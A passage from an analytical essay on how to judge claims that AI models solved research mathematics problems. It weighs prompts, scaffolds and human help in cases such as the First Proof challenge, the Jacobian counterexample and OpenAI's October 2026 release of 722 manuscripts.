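- Have other agents attack each candidate proof with a list of likely errors, such as mistaking a closed path for a cycle or accidentally creating a new bridge.
- Work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

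Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that "most of that prompt is scaffolding" to get the model to make enough effort (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

Thomas Bloom called the result "a very nice proof" and noted that it was short and elementary enough for someone to have found it in the 1980s. He suspects people missed it because the key step needs a small, counterintuitive change to the obvious approach. A mathematician might try the obvious version, see it fail and move on, while the AI keeps trying variations.

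Bloom also traced the main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper didn't mention. He doubts that the model came up with the strategy independently, since it usually begins by looking for related papers. The prompt banned searching for a solution, but the model could still have learned the ideas in training.

When The Decoder reported the result, Bloom had given the most detailed public assessment, and mathematicians had not yet fully verified the proof. On 14 July, Howlett wrote that the proof seemed to have settled the question.

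If the model found the proof because it persisted, its success may be partly due to the prompt that told it to persist. Moalla and colleagues found that, on their six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, with the same $150 limit on each attempt. The detailed prompts described the available tools and told the model not to give up just because a problem was open.

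Neither news report includes the result of a simpler run on the cycle double cover conjecture, so we also don't know how much the 64 agents contributed. A fair test would be to give 64 separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol a one-line prompt and the same total number of tokens. Giving the full prompt to an older model would show how much the newer model contributed. Outsiders can run this second test because the prompt is public, provided the older model can't look up the proof.

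### Whether the scaffold counts

OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings people use with its models. It trains the models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex keep it there too. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions OpenAI did not train them for. ARC Prize wants the same interface for every company's model. It believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the system has to decide for itself what to write down.

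Each position suits a different purpose. Someone choosing a product needs its score with the normal settings, because that is the performance they will get. Someone who wants to know what the model learned in training, or how it would perform where nobody has built supporting software for it, needs its score with as little of that software as possible. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately.

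The case for counting the scaffold is much weaker if its builders designed it for the test. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, told OpenAI that harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as reports state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize puts scores from specially built harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

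A scaffold written in general terms may still suit only the tasks its builders tried it on. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with them and revise the code twice. The 27 series of scaffolds scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum. Scores improved more on the five games than on games the researchers had held back, so only the held-back games are a good test of whether a scaffold is general. It is also easier to count a scaffold as part of a model's ability if the model wrote it than if engineers did, although in this study the researchers supplied the models' starting software.

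When judging a claim that a model has surpassed people, the best guide to what the software should provide is what the people had. Participants in ARC-AGI-3 could remember their plans from one move to the next, so letting the model keep its reasoning between moves removes a handicap that no participant faced. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels in the Provider Adapter harness at max effort. This is good evidence that it plays these games more efficiently than a typical person, but not that it plays better than the best players.

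In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote programs to find its way through a maze and predict the movements of patrols. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Similarly, 64 agents that check one another's proofs should be compared with a research team, not with a mathematician working alone.

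## Identifying what people contributed

Testers can measure a scaffold's effect by switching it off, but they can't do this for the people who chose the problem, read the drafts and decided which answer to publish. A proof looks much the same whether a model wrote it after one prompt or after a week of exchanges with specialists, so readers depend on records of what people did.

### Where people can help

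| Point | What a person can add | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A question that is likely to yield, in a form a model can work on | The list of candidate problems, including the rejected ones |
| Wording the prompt | Which answer to aim for, how long to persist, which mistakes to avoid | Every prompt in full, including earlier versions |
| Hinting at a method | The idea on which the proof depends | Complete, dated transcripts |
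| Stopping bad runs | A judgment that an approach is hopeless | A log of discarded runs, with the reason for stopping each |
| Picking the best output | The ability to recognise a correct answer | All the candidate answers, and how someone chose between them |
| Repairing and writing up | Missing steps, corrections, credit to earlier work | The model's original output alongside the published version |

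The choice of problem is easy to overlook because it comes before the model does anything. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, argue that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out the question and developing frameworks for answering it. Most of the questions in their test were lemmas, small theorems that lead up to a larger one, and they had put considerable effort into identifying these as the crucial steps. A model that proves such a lemma with no further help still starts from a question that a specialist has identified.

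Without seeing the prompt, outsiders can only guess how much of the remaining work the model did. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had proposed a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, and that an internal model had then proved it. A physics blog post, *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), tries to reconstruct what happened. Its author's best guess is that the internal model started from four formulas in the paper and a fairly specific prompt, then worked for 12 hours without further input. How impressive that is depends on what the prompt told the model to look for.

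A short hint from a person can account for most of a model's success. Suppose a problem has 20 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and a model that takes the right one completes the proof 40 percent of the time. If the model chooses an approach at random, it succeeds in 2 percent of attempts. If a specialist names the right approach in one sentence, the success rate rises to 40 percent.

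The transcript of a successful run doesn't show whether people stopped other runs or chose among outputs. A company can publish a genuine, complete transcript without mentioning that someone abandoned nine other runs.

Repairs are the hardest to classify. Suppose a reviewer asks a model to explain a step, and the model's longer explanation makes the proof rigorous. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) think this could still count as the model's own work if the transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer supplied no mathematical ideas. But they point out that on research problems, only an expert would know which step to ask about.

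Mathematicians often question one another in this way. According to Quanta Magazine, Terence Tao thought he had found a flaw in an argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on the Erdős problems site, but he accepted the argument after van Doorn explained it. That exchange didn't make it Tao's proof. When the author is a model, though, people also want to know whether it would have noticed the gap without the question, and they can't learn that from the improved proof.

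### First Proof's first batch

The first batch of First Proof drew submissions with very different amounts of human help. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already solved each one, usually in about five pages or less, and kept the proofs secret until the end of 13 February.

The organisers wanted to know what AI systems could do without an expert involved. Their rule was that a system should not rely on "human input for any mathematical idea or content", or on help in isolating the core of the problem. They invited participants to share complete transcripts but didn't require it. They had no formal grading scheme and said the questions were not yet a benchmark.

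The First Proof team tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one prompt and no reruns. They chose not to discuss the problems with the models, although they expected that doing so would have produced better answers. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems but got only the ninth and tenth right.

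The models had some help with both of those problems, even though nobody prompted them further. A nearly identical proof for the ninth already existed. The tenth is to explain how a "preconditioned conjugate gradient" solver, a standard tool for large systems of equations, can speed up a particular calculation. The models were therefore given the method and had to work out the details and how much computation it requires.

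#### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that they came from an internal model still in training. The model solved problems 9 and 10 first, problem 6 later in its training, and problem 4 two days after that. The answers therefore came from several versions of the model.

OpenAI called the human supervision "limited", but it covered several of the points in the table:

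- Its researchers sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After experts had commented on some of the proofs, the researchers asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

Credit for the suggested strategies is hard to divide. If a strategy first appeared in one of the model's own attempts, the idea was the model's, but a person decided it was worth pursuing. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by one of the organisers, calls this kind of human input strictly against the rules. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

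Clear transcripts would at least have let outsiders judge how much the human help mattered, but the researchers had not kept them, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. On 20 February OpenAI added an appendix describing a procedure that needs no human intervention. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* quotes the appendix as saying that OpenAI's staff had "orchestrated the model work manually" for the original answers, and that they expected the automatic procedure to do about as well. The Stack reports that they had tried it on only one of the proofs. Its success there shows that the model could solve that problem without their help, but is very weak evidence that it could solve the other four.

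Keeping a record is not especially difficult. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) documents another attempt at the ten problems, in which a man named Joe directed two copies of Claude and used OpenAI's Codex as a checker for about 48 hours. It reproduces excerpts from his prompts, Codex's output and the dated notes saved with each change to the files, and marks when the strategy changed. A reader who wanted to count the hints would need the complete files, because the paper includes only excerpts.

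#### Google DeepMind's submission

Google DeepMind took the rule more literally. Feng and colleagues pasted the ten problems into Aletheia without changing a word. Gemini then followed a fixed prompt to check each answer, correct small errors and format the result. No person asked the system to clarify anything, even when the reviewers didn't understand a point. The team emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so a dated copy exists from before the official proofs came out.

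People still made one choice. The team ran Aletheia on two different versions of Gemini and used its own expertise to pick the preferred answer to each problem. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four:

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
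| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | 4 | 5, one of them disputed |

Taking the best answer to each problem gives a score of six. Choosing between the two versions by coin toss would have given 4.5 on average, so expert selection added about one and a half problems out of ten. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many attempts can give a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability, though they read the rules as allowing such selection.

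The experts disagreed on whether the proof for problem 8 would be publishable after minor revisions, which was the team's standard for a correct answer. They largely agreed on the mathematics, and most found parts of the proof vague or sketchy.

#### How many answers survived

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives the tally after experts had examined the answers:

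| Submission | Human help | Answers that seemed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' tests of public models | One prompt for each problem | 2 |
| OpenAI's internal model | Strategies, expert feedback, choice between attempts | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | Choice between two answers | 6, one disputed |

OpenAI originally expected six of its answers to be correct, but withdrew its claim for problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The two companies' answers covered eight problems between them. Amateurs and mathematicians who built scaffolds around public models solved only one problem that no model had solved in the organisers' tests.

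Scientific American suggests that the gap between the companies and the public may exist because the companies had better models, better scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Scaffolds and prompting clearly mattered to some participants. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed solutions to two problems, and the first lesson in their *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* is that one prompt isn't enough.

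Aletheia's six answers are better evidence than OpenAI's five of what an AI system can do alone, because Aletheia's only known human help was someone choosing between two finished answers. But both accounts come from the companies, so the organisers insisted on running every system themselves in the second batch.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in a casual post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. He later claimed the Riemann hypothesis.

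The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to take each point to another point. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v), which takes every point back to where it started. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is locally invertible, which means it can be undone within a small enough region around any point. For polynomial maps over the complex numbers, a determinant that is never zero must be constant. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant has a polynomial inverse for the whole space.

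Alpöge's counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions. To check it, you confirm that its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then find two different points that the map sends to the same point, which shows that it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others had published Lean and independent checks the same day.

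These checks settle whether the map works, but not who found it. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Both credits can be read in at least two ways. Mathew may have suggested the conjecture as a target or helped write the prompt. The model may have produced the finished map, or it may have produced calculations that Alpöge used to work out the map himself.

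Other accounts describe a different division of work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a model working on the problem while people watched the World Cup final. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a mathematical explanation, says the result was obtained "using the Fable AI", which would be accurate whichever account is right.

Alpöge's contribution depends largely on what he asked for. If he told the model to look for a counterexample, he gave it a valuable hint. He could have narrowed the search much further by specifying three dimensions or a particular form of map. A complete transcript would show whether the decisive formula first appeared in a prompt or in a reply. Without one, it is safe to credit Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 together, but not to conclude that the model would have found the map from the conjecture alone.

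### When people contribute data

Credit is harder to divide in biology because people may contribute measurements as well as ideas. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover an enzyme system, and a university group might reply that it had already been studying the system and had shared its findings with the model.

The two statements wouldn't contradict each other, because "helped to discover" allows for other contributors. But the group's account would affect how we judge the novelty of the result and the model's share of it. If the group had already identified the enzymes and what they do, the model may have added little beyond a summary. But if the group's findings were mostly raw measurements, recognising an unknown system in them could have been a real contribution.

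How the findings could have reached the model would also matter. A transcript of the conversation that led to the company's claim would show whether they were included in it. But if the group shared them in a separate conversation, they could have influenced the result only by another route, such as later training, which that transcript would not show. Investigators would need the group's messages to the model and dated laboratory records, as well as the company's records of what the model had trained on and what it received during the work.

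A rerun would be less useful in biology than in mathematics. A tester can give a model only the statement of a conjecture, but a biological question usually comes with data that people spent years collecting. To measure the model's contribution, a tester could give the model and a separate group of biologists the same data from before the discovery and see whether either identifies the system.

### Labels for human involvement

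Mathematicians who follow the Erdős problems have had more practice than most at describing what people and AI each contributed. Citing a web page that Tao started to track these contributions, Scientific American reports that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved since October 2025. In most cases, the tools helped by searching the literature. Many other solutions combined known theorems, often through dialogue between the AI and a mathematician, and at least two were new proofs that needed little human input.

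The usual descriptions fall into roughly four groups:

| Label | The model's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Finds a published solution | Confirm that it answers the question |
| Formalisation | Writes a known proof in Lean | Supply the proof and check the formal statement |
| Collaboration | Supplies some of the steps | Supply the others, or guide the model |
| Autonomous | Supplies the whole proof | Choose the problem and check the answer |

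Such labels do not fit Problem #367. According to Tao's account, as summarised in dwohnitmok's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Van Doorn proposed a disproof, Tao used Gemini Deep Think to verify an identity it depended on, and Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to write the proof in Lean.

Mathematicians can reasonably disagree about how to label this result, because the label depends on which step they think mattered most. The obvious label, "collaboration", would fit equally well if Gemini had found the disproof and van Doorn had checked the identity. "Formalisation" is correct for Aristotle's part but omits Gemini's. Someone who considers the identity routine might call the result human work with AI assistance. "Autonomous" is clearly wrong for the disproof as a whole, though Gemini may well have dealt with the identity on its own.

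Listing who did what avoids the problem. Feng and colleagues publish their results with a "Human-AI Interaction card" that gives the prompts and responses in order and links to the full text. A card for #367 would have three entries, and readers could decide how much weight to give each.

Cards are also limited because they record messages but not decisions. The card for Aletheia's First Proof answers shows the problem, the response, the checking prompt and the final output, but not the experts' choice between the two versions of Aletheia, which the paper discloses elsewhere. A complete card would include every point at which a person could have changed the outcome, even if they typed nothing.

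### What an assisted result is worth

A theorem is equally true whoever had the idea, and a mathematician who proves it in a week with a model's help, when it would otherwise have taken a year, has gained a great deal. That gain should be measured by comparing experts who have the model with experts who don't. OpenAI said that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the First Proof problems in a week. OpenAI's five answers also took about a week and relied on expert feedback, so they don't show that the model added much to what such experts could do.

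In an invented example of a full test, specialists working alone solve 3 of 20 problems in a week, a model working alone solves 2, and the specialists solve 9 when they use the model. Leaving luck aside, the specialists and the model solved at most five different problems separately, so working together produced at least four more. The model is very valuable to the specialists because it triples their output. A company that buys the same model but employs no specialists should expect two solutions. If the developer announces only the nine solutions, neither the specialists nor the company can work out what the model would do for them.

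A model that received human help may not have needed it. OpenAI's model might have solved the same five problems without anyone suggesting a strategy or asking for a clarification. OpenAI could test this by giving the final version of the model only the problem statements, with no access to the published solutions, and reporting every answer.

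## Assessing OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub and credited them all to one unnamed internal model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Outsiders can check much of this material, but they can't run the model.

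### The company's claim

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research problems in an internal evaluation, which it had expanded because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy. Most results followed one fixed procedure, and OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

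If this account is accurate, the October results are better evidence about the model itself than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took about 10,000 agents and researchers who passed ideas between groups.

At least two results did not follow the fixed procedure. One is a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. The case covers shapes called CM abelian varieties. The other is the most celebrated result in the release, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. People also edited the zeta function paper to make it more readable.

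The Riemann hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that their real parts lie between 0 and 1, but within that strip they could rule out only a thin region along each edge, which narrows further up the strip. OpenAI's 199-page paper rules out every zero with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, every non-trivial zero with real part below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is roughly 10^21, compared with 10^12 if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

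The zeta result is an exception, so it is not an example of what the model can do with one prompt and three hours of computing. Many summaries mention the result alongside those figures.

### What 372 out of 4,000 measures

372 is 9.3 percent of 4,000. But according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63 percent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 percent. The remaining 10 percent contain other kinds of progress.

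| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a Lean proof on 6 October | 127 | 3.2% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 | 3.9% |

(Some of the Lean proofs may cover special cases, so the last two rows do not count full solutions.)

With so many problems, the 95 percent margin of error around 9.3 percent is less than one percentage point. The main uncertainty is about what OpenAI counted.

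Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff chose the results they considered especially important and grouped them into families. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also says the company published the manuscripts it judged significant enough. The 9.3 percent is therefore the share of problems that led to a publication. The true share of problems solved could be higher, because the model may have solved others that the staff thought too minor to publish, or lower, if there are undiscovered errors. Families and problems are also different units, since one family might answer several of the 4,000 problems.

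The staff may have left out many minor results. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs of problems on Proof Atlas, a list of the 500 most important open problems as ranked by AI systems. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model apparently solved 18 percent of the Proof Atlas problems, but OpenAI published results on only about 8 percent of the rest, which were probably easier.

The number 4,000 is even less informative. OpenAI's announcement mentions statistics on attempted problems, but Hindustan Times, Free Press Journal and Leech and colleagues report only the total. Hindustan Times also reports that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the problems or how many attempts it made at each. The phrase "a single prompt to a single agent" may describe only the run that produced the paper. If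 every problem got five attempts and all were equally hard, a success rate of about 2 percent per attempt would be enough to solve 9.3 percent of them.

The three-hour average has the same limitation because it excludes failures. If the model made one attempt at each problem and its failures took as long as its successes, OpenAI would have spent about 32 hours of computing per published family and 51 per claimed full solution. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimate, each claimed full solution would have cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

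### The earlier figure of 45 percent

In September, OpenAI announced that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. Leech and colleagues attribute a much higher success rate, 45 percent, to that announcement. They link to a post on X by the mathematician Elliot Glazer but don't explain which problems the rate covers.

The 45 percent rate can hardly describe the same 4,000 problems by the same standard, because the model would have had to solve 1,800 of them, nearly five times the number of families OpenAI published. The rate would fit the September count if the company had tried the model on somewhat more than 220 problems, perhaps easier or more carefully chosen ones, but this is only a guess. Without the list, nobody can tell whether the drop from 45 to 9.3 percent reflects harder problems, a stricter definition of success or the staff's choice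 of what to publish.

### Which results outsiders could check

Anyone can download the Lean files and run them. The zeta theorem is one of the easiest to check, because its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib. An outsider has repeated the check. The theorem gained further support in November, when Alpöge released his Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (OpenAI's paper also covers related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, which the Riemann hypothesis does not.)

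For most of the other Lean proofs, people still had to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. Some results without Lean proofs are also easy to check. Seventy-eight of the 372 are counterexamples, and a program can test some kinds directly.

Experts have to read the rest, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. By 10 October it had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 proofs. It records each correction as a new version and keeps the old one public, so readers can see what changed.

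In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. This inference is reasonable for crude errors but much less convincing for subtle ones, since few people can have read even one of the longest papers closely within days. The three withdrawals from 722 manuscripts are a lower limit on the number of fatal errors.

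Some papers also depend on others in the release. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. The new 62-page paper claims the same for solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other new manuscripts that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, there would be an 86 percent chance that all three were correct.

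### Whether the problems were open and hard

There is little doubt that the best-known problems in the release had received serious, sustained effort, which most of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved in 2025 had not. One manuscript claims that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 steps when n is very large. The previous exponent was about 2.37, and specialists had lowered it by less than 0.01 since 1990. Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her.

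Such a record doesn't mean the model's ideas are new. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain when you remove the multiples of certain primes. But the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which would be a new combination on the scale used for the Erdős problems. The theorem itself surprised specialists. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

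Less is known about the hundreds of obscure results. When Google DeepMind's Aletheia tried all the Erdős problems listed as open, nine of its 13 correct answers were already known. Some of OpenAI's results could also have been known already, depending on how carefully the company searched the literature. It has promised better citations in future releases, which suggests that it was not fully satisfied with the citations in this one. Mowshowitz also quotes a user called Sauers, who claimed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models had already solved some of the problems. He offers no check of that claim. If it is true, those results were not new on 6 October, but they would also be replications.

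### A human score of zero

The release has no human baseline. People scored zero on the 4,000 problems because OpenAI was looking for problems that nobody had solved. That zero measures human ability as poorly as the 100 percent scored by ARC Prize's human panel, because the choice of problems fixed both scores. A fair comparison would also need problems that mathematicians had recently solved without publishing the answers, to see how many the model misses.

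Several mathematicians compared the model with people. Alex Kontorovich wrote that the zeta theorem would have won a human author an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Timothy Gowers had said before the release that AI systems had risen within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. These are informed opinions about the best results, but they don't show that the model is as dependable as a top researcher, who would rarely submit a long proof with a fatal gap.

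The release better supports a claim about the model's speed and breadth. No mathematician works at research level in number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and computational complexity at once, and the model produced results in all four within weeks. Where its proofs have been vetted, the model solved problems that people had long tried and failed to solve, but the release cannot establish whether a person could have solved them.

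### One prompt and one agent

OpenAI's own statements are almost the only evidence that the model worked alone. Leech and colleagues found prompts and compressed summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Engadget reported at the release that OpenAI had published no prompts, so the company may have added them later or early readers may have missed them.

The published wording includes some encouragement, with Mowshowitz quoting a line that tells the model it is expected to settle the problem completely, whether or not people consider it open. This guidance is much lighter than the long prompt behind the cycle double cover proof, and it contains no mathematics. But a prompt could help a great deal just by stating which answer to aim for, and readers can't rule this out for the 362 families without published prompts.

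The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two earlier results. If the paper came from one prompt to one agent, that agent either proved those results too or was given them. If it was given them, the model still did the mathematics, but a person or a program had decided which earlier results would be useful. The same two possibilities apply to the four other papers that cite the zeta theorem.

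Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, advised people to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until they can replicate the results with the model. He is right, but if the low average for computing is accurate, groups of thousands of agents can't have produced most of these papers.

### What nobody outside could rerun

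OpenAI said on 6 October that it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. In mid-November, Mint still described the model behind the company's physics result as unreleased. Until outsiders have access to the model, they can't measure how often it would solve any of the 372 problems again. OpenAI has not announced repeat measurements like those it made for the unit distance conjecture.

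Even if OpenAI releases the model, reruns will be hard to interpret because the solutions are now public. The unsolved problems would make a better test. If OpenAI published the roughly 3,600 problems for which it released no result, other teams could try them with their own models, and mathematicians could see whether the failures had anything in common. The list would have to mark those the model had solved but the staff had left out of the release.

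The release is still good evidence of breadth, because a model with one lucky idea would be very unlikely to produce hundreds of results in many fields. But a mathematician can't use 9.3 percent as the chance that the model would solve a new problem, because that chance depends on how closely the problem resembles the 4,000 problems.

### What the advisory group asked for

Mathematicians had told OpenAI a week earlier what such a release should contain. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board. They chose to form an independent group instead and invited the others. Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members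 are unpaid and may speak freely in public, except about confidential matters.

The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. If a company has results anyway, the group recommends two courses. When a mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. When nobody understands it yet, the company should meet a longer list of conditions:

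| Request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Gave no name |
| Publish the prompts and summarised reasoning | Did so for ten families |
| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | Gave an average in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Had them for 34% of families at release and 42% by 10 October |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 but no list of failures |
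| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Search the literature, cite related work and write in the usual style | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Meeting the requests about problems and failures would have answered most of the questions that the 9.3 percent figure leaves open. It would also have taken little effort, because a company needs a list of the problems to run an evaluation.

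Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes the advisory group's warning that its involvement did not validate the results. Some reports made the group's role sound like an endorsement. Engadget, for example, described the breakthroughs as confirmed by the group.

### The results of 26 October

Three weeks later OpenAI announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and tried a different way of releasing each. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that the company simply published the mathematics. For computer science it published the model's output and asked outside experts to explain it. It gave the physics to another group of experts, who would decide when to publish.

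The mathematics paper claims to prove Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, about how waves behave, in every dimension. Mathematicians already knew that Sogge's conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. They had proved the Kakeya conjecture in up to three dimensions.

The computer science paper contains a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Most experts believed the hypothesis, and researchers have assumed it in hundreds of papers. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose it, agreed to lead the group studying the disproof. They are well placed to find a mistake and would learn the most from a correct proof.

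The physics result was a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, quotes OpenAI's dates. The model produced the proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI therefore already had one of its most important results on 6 October but left it out of that day's release. The release gave an incomplete list of the model's successes as well as its failures.

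OpenAI withheld the written proof after announcing the result. The physicist David Gross and four colleagues, whom the company called "shepherds", wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. AGMAI called for immediate release. On 10 November the five physicists accepted the existence proof and published the Lean code, and they released the written proof later that month. Outsiders did not have to wait for the written proof, because within hours of getting the code other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, also by Woit.

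Woit's main objection is that the theorem does not meet the official requirement. A compactness argument constructs a theory by showing that some of a sequence of approximations must approach a limit. It can establish that the limit exists without showing that it behaves as the theory should. The official problem excludes such "weak existence" unless the author also proves further properties of the limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof gives only weak existence, but the committee accepted that the Lean statement matches the problem. The code is public, so specialists can settle the dispute by comparing the properties it proves with the official text. Until they do, it is premature to credit the model with half of a Millennium problem.

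This result may also have been within human capability. Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone. But it builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. On that view, the field lacked people willing to carry out a very long and complicated programme.

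OpenAI's claims about other physical theories have even less support. It also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of the known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that this completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. He calls the committee's assessment of this material highly incomplete.

### Criticism and replies

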